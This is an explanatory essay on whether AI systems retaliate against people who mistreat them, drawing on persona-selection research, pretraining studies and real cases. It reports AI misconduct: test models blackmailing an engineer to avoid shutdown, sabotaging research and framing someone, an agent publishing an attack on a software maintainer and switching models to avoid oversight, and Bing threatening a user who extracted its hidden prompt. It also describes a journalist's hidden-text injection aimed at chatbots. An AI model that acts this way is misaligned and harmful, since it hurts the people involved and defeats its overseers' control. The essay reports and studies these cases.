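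Most importantly, the team measured what the models said, and complaining is different from retaliating. A model that has just played an exploited worker may well stay in character when asked about unions. The persona theory described earlier predicts this, and the team describes the models as role-playing. A survey answer about restructuring society doesn't harm the manager, but if the model started leaving errors in the manager's documents, that would be retaliation even if it was role-playing.

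The team suggests that discontented agents might shirk or sabotage their work, but didn't test this. Hall said in June 2026, "We really want to connect this to actual behavior" (Gilson, 2026, *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*). For example, he said, an agent's news summaries might or might not change when its stated politics do.

Researchers could test the fear more directly by giving a model notes showing that one user had insulted earlier models for months and another had thanked them, then having both users send the same requests. A cooler tone toward the first user would show that the notes had affected the model, while hidden errors, withheld warnings or worse advice for that user alone would show retaliation. Because hostile text might simply distract the model, the researchers would also need to test it with notes recording abuse by a third person. If it did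 equally badly after reading those, its worse answers to the first user would not be evidence of retaliation.

A model can complain without acting on the complaint. Free Systems opens its account with a note that Gemini 3 Pro wrote to a future Worker C after one of the sessions. Gemini urged its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for some way to be heard, but to "simply execute the task as given" if there was none.

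## Experiments on how training text shapes a model's character

Dana's insult is very unlikely to change a later model noticeably, since her whole chat might make up a millionth of a post-training set. But many millions of people talk to chatbots and write about AI, and developers train models on a lot of that text. Together, these people might affect whether a later AI is inclined to retaliate.

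### What revenge stories could do

In the persona theory of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, post-training selects a character that pretraining made available, and every post-training example is evidence about that character. Training a model to answer a message in a certain way makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way. The strictest version of the idea is Bayes' rule:

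P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

P(character) is how plausible the character was as the Assistant after pretraining. P(examples | character) is how likely that character is to give the replies in the post-training examples. The researchers think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence but useful for working out what the theory predicts.

Suppose the Assistant could have only one of two characters, forgiving or vengeful, and pretraining makes the odds of the vengeful one 1 to 9. (All the numbers are invented.) In one post-training example, a user is insulting and the Assistant replies calmly. If the forgiving character would do that 80 percent of the time and the vengeful one 20 percent, the example divides the odds of the vengeful one by four. Five such examples reduce them to about 1 to 9,000. If the pretraining text were full of wronged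 machines taking revenge, the odds might start even, but the same five examples would still reduce them to about 1 to 1,000.

This works only if the examples distinguish the two characters. A vengeful character that waits for an opportunity would also reply calmly in a chat window, where it can't do much harm, so training on calm chats wouldn't change the odds set in pretraining. The theory therefore predicts that revenge stories would matter most in situations unlike those in post-training, such as when a model post-trained mostly on chats gets control of someone's email.

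Some evidence suggests that models draw on stories about AI. Anthropic researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, ending with "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. Because they had forced the model to name a secret goal, its answer shows where it gets its ideas about AI, not that it wants to make paperclips.

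Plain statements about an AI can also affect how a model behaves. According to the same account, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Text claiming that AIs will punish rude people, such as the joke about staying on the good side of our future overlords, could presumably work in the same way if there were enough of it.

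### Training models on good and bad AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether writing about AI affects a model's behavior. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained the basic version on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

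For one version, the team removed most documents about AI or menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9 percent of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents. For other versions, they kept the ordinary text and added millions of made-up documents in which AIs behave well or badly. These included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots. Some versions got 5.5 billion tokens of this material, spread throughout training at about 1 percent of the text. Others got only 500 million tokens, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end.

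To measure misbehavior, the team gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action in 2,671 scenarios that the made-up documents also covered. The team tested the models before and after giving them all the same post-training, which included more than 2 million example conversations.

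| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AIs added in midtraining | 67% | 45% |
| Bad AIs added at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good AIs added in midtraining | 6% | 24% |
| Good AIs added at the very end | 1% | 15% |

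Documents about good AIs reduced misbehavior whenever the team added them. Documents about bad AIs raised the final misbehavior rate by about 10 points when added late. But the model that got eleven times as much of this text, spread throughout training, ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. Anthropic's account cites the study as finding that more descriptions of malign AIs lead to a more malign assistant, but the study found this only for text added late.

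The simple Bayesian calculation can't produce this reversal, because the same post-training examples should always give worse final odds when the starting odds are worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Misbehavior in this model also fell sharply early in midtraining, although the proportion of documents about bad AIs hadn't changed, and they have no clear explanation for the drop. A culture full of revenge stories may therefore not produce vengeful machines, since those stories are spread throughout the training text rather than concentrated at the end.

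The first two rows of the table are the most relevant, because they compare a model trained on ordinary writing about AI with one that saw little of it. This writing raised the rate by 14 points before post-training and 4 points after it. The team also tested the post-trained models with three other instructions, such as telling the model that it was a helpful AI assistant, and found gaps of 6 to 10 points. The filter removed news, research and fiction about AI together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from fiction. It's also unclear how much these gaps would vary by chance, because the team didn't repeat the training runs, which cost about $35,000 each, with different random starting points.

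The made-up documents closely matched the test scenarios, so the team also tested on 1,503 scenarios for which it had written no documents. On these, before post-training, spreading documents about good AIs throughout training still cut misbehavior from 40 to 6 percent. Spreading documents about bad AIs the same way had no effect, but adding them late in training raised the rate to at least 60 percent.

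None of these scenarios tests revenge on a rude user. The team also ran a personality test that comes closer, with a question about whether it's okay to destroy someone's business "as a form of payback". Before post-training, models that had seen documents about good AIs scored lower for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but post-training removed most of the differences. The payback question is also about advising a vengeful human, and a model could give good advice about that while being inclined to retaliate itself.

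Other limits make it hard to apply the results to commercial chatbots. The models were small, and choosing between two lettered answers is very different from acting over several days with access to real accounts. The post-training left out the reinforcement learning that big developers now use. Two open models of about the same size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the bad action only 17 and 15 percent of the time without the added documents. Whatever their developers did differently had about as large an effect as adding billions of tokens about well-behaved AI.

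### Narrow bad behavior that spreads

Post-training can also make a model's character worse. Anthropic's account describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples had nothing to do with either. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving in ways that conflict with what the developers intended.

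According to the persona theory, the broad misbehavior arises because someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more plausible. A malicious Assistant misbehaves in other ways too. Two findings fit this theory. First, the broad misbehavior doesn't appear if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, presumably because providing requested code isn't a sign of malice. Second, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled the effect. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text.

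By the same reasoning, a developer that rewarded spiteful replies to insults could end up with a model that was spiteful in other situations. No developer would do this on purpose, but training can have unintended effects. A developer trying to produce good code wouldn't have expected the model to bring up world domination. Tice and colleagues report that later work has found emergent misalignment in realistic post-training. They also found that adding documents about good AIs to pretraining didn't protect a model against it.

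*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrowly trained models misbehaved across a broad range of questions, but much more on some than on others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict its score on that question afterward. Earlier training therefore seems to help determine where the bad behavior appears. A model that has learned to write bad code, or to snap at rude users, may not misbehave equally in other situations.

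### Teaching reasons as well as behavior

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to improve a model's character. They were working on a problem from the year before, when models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In one test, a model working as an email agent learns that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair.

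In the reasoning that the researchers quote, the model's aim in blackmailing Kyle is to stop the shutdown so that it can keep pursuing its assigned goal. This resembles retaliation, because the model threatens a person over something he is doing to it, but it would have no further reason to hurt Kyle if he canceled the shutdown. A vengeful model would have a reason to expose the affair even if doing so could no longer prevent the shutdown.

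The researchers concluded that Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of it ordinary chats, had not prepared the model for a test in which it could act on its own. It relied instead on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. Claude also misbehaved more when the test gave it another name. The persona theory predicts that revenge stories would matter in this sort of situation.

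They then compared ways to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of test, with replies that also reason about values | 30 million | 3% |
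| More of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Showing the model the right action helped only a little, but adding the reasons helped much more. The advice examples are the most surprising because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text and worked best on a broader assessment of the model's behavior. Training on near-copies of the tests improved the test results without fixing the wider problem.

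Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs together with documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. With enough of this text, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. These experiments started from a model without its usual post-training, which may be why the 65 percent is so much higher than the 22 percent in the table. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

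About 12,000 of the stories, some 30 million tokens, show what the researchers call good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, roughly the opposite of the revenge stories people worry about. Many of the stories are just about a hard conversation with a user. Adding these stories to the constitution documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, even though they weren't about blackmail. The researchers don't know whether the calmness mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

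Tice and colleagues also tried 880 million tokens of old novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked far less well than documents about specific dilemmas. The AI was often a minor character, and much of the text was about scenery and plot. Small models may also be worse at applying a lesson from a novel to a question about shutting down an AI. The Claude stories focused on the AI's decisions and its reasons for them, and were used to train far more capable models.

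A developer can thus do much to counteract bad role models, but how far the improvement extends is disputed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cautioned in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey does not reject the theory of persona selection, having helped write Anthropic's account of it. In the same update, Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

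The May results are compatible with this caution. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training generalized badly and others generalized better, and they acknowledge that even Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on the blackmail tests does not guarantee that it is safe elsewhere. A model's patience with rude users in a chat is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat them if it ran their company's payroll. Reading the model's written reasoning may not settle the matter either, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, as Lindsey notes.

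Poor generalization can also limit the damage from bad text. A model that has learned from novels how wronged robots behave may act that way only when its situation resembles a novel. This limit may not prevent retaliation, however, because an AI with power over people who once insulted it is in a situation fairly similar to those novels.

### One person's influence and everyone's

In these experiments, researchers shaped models' general dispositions with large amounts of text or smaller, carefully chosen amounts. No experiment gave a model a grudge against a particular person. A model trained on stories about bad AIs became more likely to choose a bad action in a made-up scenario, whoever was asking.

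A general disposition could still lead to harm for a particular person. A vengeful model would need to know who had mistreated it, but that information doesn't have to be in the weights. Product memory or a search of old logs could put it in the context window. The model could then have learned vengefulness from text written by millions of people and identify Dana from her own record. So the fact that training on her chat leaves no trace of her name doesn't prove she is safe.

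But Dana can't do much about the disposition by being polite. The 500 million tokens that Tice and colleagues added late in training equal 500,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each, all pushing in the same direction. Even if her manners slightly improved the next model, people who had been rude to it would benefit as much as she would. The office worker who hoped that AI would "model my manners" was right that users collectively can influence a model, but one worker's share of that influence is tiny.

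Developers have far more influence than any user. The advice examples that nearly eliminated misbehavior in the Claude tests came to 3 million tokens, equivalent to about 3,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each. Anthropic generated them with a model and had it rewrite the replies to fit the constitution. Developers who can do this don't have to accept whatever character their users' chats would produce. The public probably influences models more through what it publishes than through its chats, because developers collect public text for pretraining. Anthropic's account suggests that writing about earlier chatbots already affects how newer ones behave, as may have happened with Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

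Tice and colleagues varied what AIs do in the training text, but none of these studies varied how users treat them. Tice and colleagues' post-training data did include real users' manners, in about 302,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. The team lists no masking of the users' words, so the models learned to predict what people typed as well as the replies. But every version got the same conversations, so the experiment can't show what difference the users' manners made.

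It is unclear how more rudeness in the training text would affect a model's character. A large collection of abusive chats could make the resentful Assistant that the Anthropic researchers warn of more plausible. They add that, in their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 has expressed discomfort about being a commercial product but no resentment toward Anthropic. But chat logs also include the replies, and current chatbots usually keep helping after an insult or two. Under the persona theory, a log in which a user swears and the Assistant calmly asks which step failed is evidence that the Assistant is patient. Rude users may therefore be producing some of the text that trains later models to tolerate rudeness.

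## Cases in which a person's treatment of an AI had consequences

Outside the laboratory, a few people have provoked hostile responses from AI systems by how they treated one. The best-known cases involve a student, a journalist and a volunteer programmer. Anthropic has also banned extreme cruelty to its models since November 2026, so abusing a chatbot can have consequences under the company's rules.

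### Marvin von Hagen and Bing

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine that summarized web search results and let people chat (Microsoft, 2023). Like most chatbots, it followed hidden instructions that its developers had placed before the user's first message. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) reported that Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, soon got the chatbot to reveal what looked like these instructions. They included its internal codename, Sydney, which the chatbot called "confidential and permanent". Von Hagen posted the instructions on Twitter.

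Von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him, according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. The replies included his university, his internship at Tesla, his date of birth and the date he joined Twitter, NDTV (2023) reported. They also called him a threat. In a tweet reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Incident 503*, he quoted Bing's line "My rules are more important than not harming you". Futurism quotes Bing's complaint that he had posted "some of my secrets on Twitter", and Fox Business quotes its accusation that he and Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had "hacked my prompt".

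The software searched the web for von Hagen's name and put the results into the context window, and the model used them to write its reply. None of this information can have come from the model's weights, because von Hagen had posted the rules only days earlier, and training a large model takes far longer. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose tweet made the exchange famous, described Bing as a system that "looks through a user's tweets about Bing and threatens to exact revenge", as quoted by 91mobiles.

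The case met three of the four conditions within days, without product memory or company logs. Von Hagen created the record by tweeting, the chatbot found it through web search, and he identified himself by typing his name. Bing also named von Hagen and Liu when neither was in the conversation, after a reporter for Tom's Hardware asked it who had harmed it.

Von Hagen received only a menacing answer in a conversation he had started. The chatbot could produce hostile text but had no way to act on it. When the Tom's Hardware reporter asked how it would harm its enemies, it gave no answer and directed the reporter to suicide-prevention resources. Separate software also erased some of its more provocative replies before they had finished appearing.

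The hostile tone can be explained by the model's context window, which contained instructions to keep its rules secret, followed by web pages about a man who had published them. Someone continuing that story might well write a character who feels betrayed. The replies contained objections to his extracting and publishing the rules, but no complaints about his manners, and he could have done both politely.

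### Kevin Roose and the chatbots that came later

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had a stranger conversation with Bing the same month. He pressed it to describe its hidden desires, and it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He published the transcript, and other outlets quickly picked up the story. *'I want to be alive 😈'* (Pringle, 2023) reported on February 17 that the chatbot was telling users it loved them and wanted to escape. Microsoft restricted Bing's conversations soon afterward.

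In the months after he published the Bing transcript, Roose noticed that other companies' chatbots described him in unflattering terms. He investigated this in an August 2024 Times article, *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* Google's Gemini criticized his work as sensational. When he asked Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about him, it produced several paragraphs of complaint ending with "I hate Kevin Roose". Llama 3 had no connection to Bing and came out more than a year after the transcript.

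Roose suspected that coverage of his conversation had entered the training data of later models. Many articles linked him to the restrictions placed on a famous chatbot, so a model that learned from them could associate him with harm to AI. This is plausible because sixteen copies were enough in Wei and colleagues' experiment, and Roose's story appeared in far more places. A model asked for its feelings as an AI might then continue the story from the chatbot's side.

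Web search could explain some of the same answers. A chatbot that looks up "Kevin Roose" will find the Bing story even if it didn't learn it in training. Meta's chat app could search the web when it ran on Llama 3, but the model could also run without search. A reader can't tell from a hostile answer alone whether it came from training or search.

How quickly an answer changes is a better clue. Roose added white text on a white background to his personal website, so that software would read it but human visitors wouldn't see it. It described him to AI systems as a widely admired journalist who treated them with compassion. Within days, some chatbots were describing him more warmly. Nobody had retrained them by then, so those answers must have depended on search. Roose had also planted a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT mentioned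 the claim but identified it as a joke, which confirmed that it had read the page.

His test didn't show how much of the hostility came from training. To find out, a researcher could ask the same models about him and other technology journalists many times with search turned off, then repeat the questions with models trained before February 2023. Some of the criticism may have been unrelated to Bing, because many people accuse journalists of sensationalism and a model could repeat those accusations.

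Under the four conditions, the record was Roose's own article and the coverage of it. Later systems got it through pretraining, search or both, and his name identified him. The harm he suffered in return was slight, but it could have mattered if, for example, an employer had asked a chatbot about him. It is less clear whether this counts as retaliation. A model that repeats other people's criticism isn't punishing Roose for anything he did to an AI. Llama 3's hostile reply comes closer, but Roose had asked about its feelings, and he didn't report getting worse help from any model with ordinary work.

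It is reassuring that he could change some answers with a few hidden sentences, but someone who disliked him could have used the same method to make the answers worse.

### Scott Shambaugh and an agent with a blog

In February 2026, an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun to propose a small change meant to speed up matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up agents that act with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him.

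404 Media quotes the post's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and its accusation of "gatekeeping". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives more ordinary reasons for the rejection. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also written up the task for beginners to learn from, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

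All four conditions seem to hold here. The rejection was on GitHub, a public website where programmers share code. The agent that wrote the code was still running and could read the reply, so no later system needed to receive the record. Shambaugh's account showed his name. Most importantly, the agent could act, because it had a blog where it could publish without anyone's approval.

The post named Shambaugh, a volunteer with no public profile, and clearly brought him some critics. By his own rough estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion.

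Shambaugh wondered what another agent searching the internet would make of the attack. The next day, Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story with quotations he had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article. Any system that searches for his name may now find the attack, copies of the false quotations and his replies, much as Bing found von Hagen's tweets.

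#### What the operator had told it

At first nobody knew who ran the agent or whether that person had ordered the attack. 404 Media was wary because it had found a lot of human activity presented as AI behavior on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Shambaugh thought the text was obviously machine-written, but that a person might have requested it or told the agent to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. He also considered that the behavior might have emerged from the agent's "soul" file, a document that describes its personality and is loaded into its context window.

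OpenClaw's default version of that file includes advice to be helpful, have opinions and be resourceful, along with the words "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Shambaugh pointed out that an agent with such instructions could interpret the rejection as an attack on its identity and see an indignant article as a resourceful response. The agent can also edit the file, so its personality may drift from what its owner wrote.

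The operator later came forward anonymously. In a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

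The operator also shared the agent's soul file, which contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and to push back if humans or other AIs tried to intimidate it. The operator, who remains anonymous and so has little to lose by lying, denied ordering the post or seeing it before publication. The agent could edit its own file, so it isn't certain who wrote every line. If the operator's account is accurate, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, but its instructions made a combative response to rejection much more likely.

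#### Whether it was retaliation

PC Gamer described the post as retaliation. If the agent wrote it without a specific order, it fits the definition used here, because it penalized Shambaugh for rejecting the agent's code. The post may also have been an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it similar to the blackmail in the tests described earlier. The agent could have had both motives, and the post alone isn't enough to tell.

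If the operator did order the attack, a human used an AI system to retaliate. Shambaugh argued that this would hardly change the situation, because the agent was willing to do it and because one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. A commenter on his blog disagreed, saying that a person had very likely wanted to punish him and that blurring the difference between human and AI retaliation lets people blame software for their own behavior. Shambaugh is right about the danger to the target, but whether a person was behind the attack matters more for judging whether AI systems have vengeful dispositions of their own.

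Either way, the case offers little support for saying "please". Shambaugh provoked the agent by applying his project's rules, and it complained that he had excluded it for being an AI. A warmer rejection would still have excluded it, so to be safe from an agent like this, he would have had to accept its code.

### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* announced on October 8, 2026, that the company was changing its rules partly to address abusive behavior toward its models. The new policy, which took effect on November 12, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward the models. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* reported that the clause appears in a section on cruel and psychologically harmful conduct, alongside rules against promoting bullying and glamorizing suicide.

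The clause is a small part of the update. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, covered the policy on the day it took effect and led with fake websites and political campaigns. Most other press coverage was about cruelty to Claude.

CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as limiting the rule to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. It would clearly allow Dana's "You're useless" and a horror writer's torture scene, and probably most of the few rude conversations in the Stanford study.

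#### What happens to someone who breaks it

A chatbot's main response to mistreatment is to end the conversation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in August 2025, according to Jackson (2025), *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect 'Model Welfare'*. Claude was to use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* lists reasons to use it other than insults, including requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with terrorism.

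The penalty is mild, since the user can't send more messages in that conversation but can start another one immediately. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude also isn't supposed to end a chat if the user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else. Under the definitions used here, ending a chat is withdrawal, not retaliation. It goes further than anything the models could do in the July 2026 abuse experiment.

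It is less clear whether Anthropic will also suspend accounts. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, cites a reply on X by Edwin of ClaudeDevs, who wrote that ending conversations would remain the primary way to handle abuse, and adds that the new wording doesn't mention bans. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users, limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access if it suspects any violation. Anthropic could therefore ban someone for cruelty under the general rules, even if it doesn't intend to do so often.

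The policy covers anyone who sends text to Anthropic's models, including customers of other companies whose products use Claude. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) names only Claude.ai and Claude Code as places where Claude can end a conversation. Someone who torments a shop's Claude-based assistant may therefore be breaking the rule without any risk that the assistant will end the conversation.

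When Anthropic introduced the feature, it expected that the vast majority of users would never see Claude end a conversation. Goa notes that the company published no figures then or with the new policy, so outsiders can't check how often any of this happens.

#### Why Anthropic has the rule

Anthropic introduced the conversation-ending feature because its models might have interests that matter morally, a question EconoTimes reports the company is still examining. The feature is part of its exploratory work on "model welfare" and followed tests in which Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed signs resembling distress when users pushed it, and tended to leave abusive conversations when it could. This behavior doesn't establish that the model felt anything. The company's explanation isn't based on fear that an AI will take revenge.

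It is uncertain whether AI models are conscious. Goa reports that in April 2025 Kyle Fish, Anthropic's first dedicated AI welfare researcher, put the chance that a current model was conscious at about 15 percent. Estimates inside the company for one earlier model had ranged from 0.15 to 15 percent. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20 percent.

TechRadar also mentions a theory that Anthropic wants better training data. The company might prefer fewer abusive chats, but it can filter them out without banning anything, and those in which Claude stays calm may even be useful. The theory isn't impossible, but the company's stated reason explains the exemptions better, since a dark story or a test could add as much unpleasant text to the training data as real cruelty.

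#### Objections to the rule

International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reports warnings that the rule encourages people to treat machines as though they had human feelings. That could do real harm if it made lonely users more attached to chatbots. However, users can follow the rule without believing that Claude has feelings, and it requires much less than politeness. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, which mocks the rule, concedes that people are still free to swear at Claude.

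International Business Times UK also asks how Anthropic will judge borderline cases, and this objection is harder to answer. Whether something is "needless" or has "no discernible purpose" depends on what the user was trying to do, which the text may not show. A week before the announcement, people argued online about an "AI torture chamber", a project that got models to output "Ow" repeatedly. Its creator could call that research, but so could someone doing the same thing for fun. The usual penalty is having to open a new chat, so a wrong decision will normally do little harm. It would matter more if Anthropic began to suspend accounts.

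Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had attacked Anthropic's general approach a month before the rule. According to Goa, Suleyman considers it circular because Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain, and Claude then behaves as though this uncertainty were real. This is a good reason to give little weight to Claude's estimate of its own consciousness, but it doesn't show that the probability is zero. Suleyman argues for that separately, saying that consciousness is very likely a biological property that software can't have.

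Suleyman also warns that it may be impossible to control an AI that believes it may be conscious and has rights. His warning is close to the fear of a resentful AI, but it implies a policy opposite to Anthropic's. Treating the model well is one response to the risk of the resentful persona that Marks and colleagues describe, whereas Suleyman would avoid teaching the model that it can be mistreated. No experiment has compared the two approaches, so there is little basis for confidence in either.

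Other critics think the attention is misplaced. Prada (2026), in *Anthropic Is Banning 'Cruel' Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*, suggests that protecting a chatbot raises questions about how the technology industry treats people. It does, but the two concerns don't obviously compete, since a rule against tormenting Claude takes nothing from anyone else. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services firm, defended the rule without appealing to consciousness, comparing AI systems to a mirror that reflects what people put in. His argument resembles Arnet's point about callousness and would justify the rule even if Claude felt nothing.

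### What Anthropic promised its retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model before retiring it, including about its preferences, but didn't promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were mostly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who had become attached to particular models.

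The announcement, *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, listed a safety risk as well as welfare among its reasons. Some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional tests when they faced replacement, as in the blackmail test with Kyle. Anthropic took into account how an AI might respond to its treatment, and hoped that models would have less cause to resist retirement if it wasn't final.

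Anthropic's precaution differs from a user's. Anthropic decides whether a model keeps running and what the next one learns, so its conduct can change the model's situation. It was also responding to behavior that researchers had seen in tests. A user who says "thank you" controls neither decision, and no comparable test has shown a model punishing someone for not saying it.

Keeping a model's weights doesn't preserve a list of rude users. If Anthropic restarted an old model in 2040, the model could read a user's earlier chat only if someone put the chat back into its context window.

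### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the person did | How the system knew | What identified the person | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hagen | Published Bing's hidden rules | Web search | He typed his name | Threatening replies |
| Roose | Published a disturbing chat | Web search, probably training too | His name in the question | Hostile descriptions |
| Shambaugh | Rejected an agent's code | A public reply on GitHub | His GitHub account | A published attack |
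| A user who is cruel to Claude | Repeated, purposeless abuse | The open conversation | Usually an account | An ended chat, possibly limits on the account |

In each case, the person could be identified from public text or an account. No system worked out who had typed an anonymous insult or searched old private chats for one. The consequences came through web search, an agent with permission to publish, or a company's rules. Llama 3's answer about Roose is the closest case to a grudge stored in a model's weights. If the answer came from training, its source was a story repeated in newspapers around the world, and the model took no action beyond giving the answer.

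The three men also hadn't been especially rude. Von Hagen and Roose probed a chatbot and published the results, and Shambaugh turned down a contribution. Being more polite probably wouldn't have protected any of them. Staying out of public disputes involving AI would have worked better, but that is bad advice for a journalist or a software maintainer.

These cases are a poor guide to how often such consequences occur, because they became known through posts and articles by the people involved. If a model gave worse advice to someone whose saved notes described them as abusive, that person might never notice. In 2023, Bing could only write threats in a chat window, but by 2026 an agent could publish its attack, and its operator left it running for another six days.

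## Whether courtesy makes sense as insurance

Someone who thinks retaliation is very unlikely can still say "please" to guard against it. Courtesy takes a couple of seconds, and they fear they could lose the rest of their life. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and by the same reasoning even a tiny chance of a vengeful AI might justify so little effort. Altman's "you never know" is a less serious version of this argument.

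### Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk

Arnet notes the resemblance to an argument by Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician. Pascal thought that reason couldn't settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet one way or the other by how they live. In the usual version, as explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, believers get an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value. If p is the probability that God exists and f is the value of believing in a God who doesn't:

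expected value of believing = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

The expected value of not believing is finite, so believing is the better bet however small p is, as long as it isn't zero.

The argument for courtesy is weaker than Pascal's because losing one's life to a machine is a finite loss, which, as Arnet points out, more likely concerns can outweigh. A polite chatbot user therefore needs to know how likely retaliation is, whereas Pascal's argument didn't depend on the size of the probability. The user also has more evidence than Pascal thought he had, since people can look up how long a company keeps chats and test how models respond to abuse.

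Imagining an infinite punishment, such as an AI that tortures copies of rude people forever, doesn't make the argument work. The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek objected to Pascal that any plan with some chance of ending in belief also has infinite expected value, even a plan to ignore the question and get a hamburger. Similarly, a user who resolves never to write "please" might still become polite one day, and any chance of an infinite benefit has infinite expected value. Rude and polite plans would then be equally good. Philosophers have proposed repairs, such as choosing the option most likely to bring the infinite reward, but then the size of the probabilities matters again.

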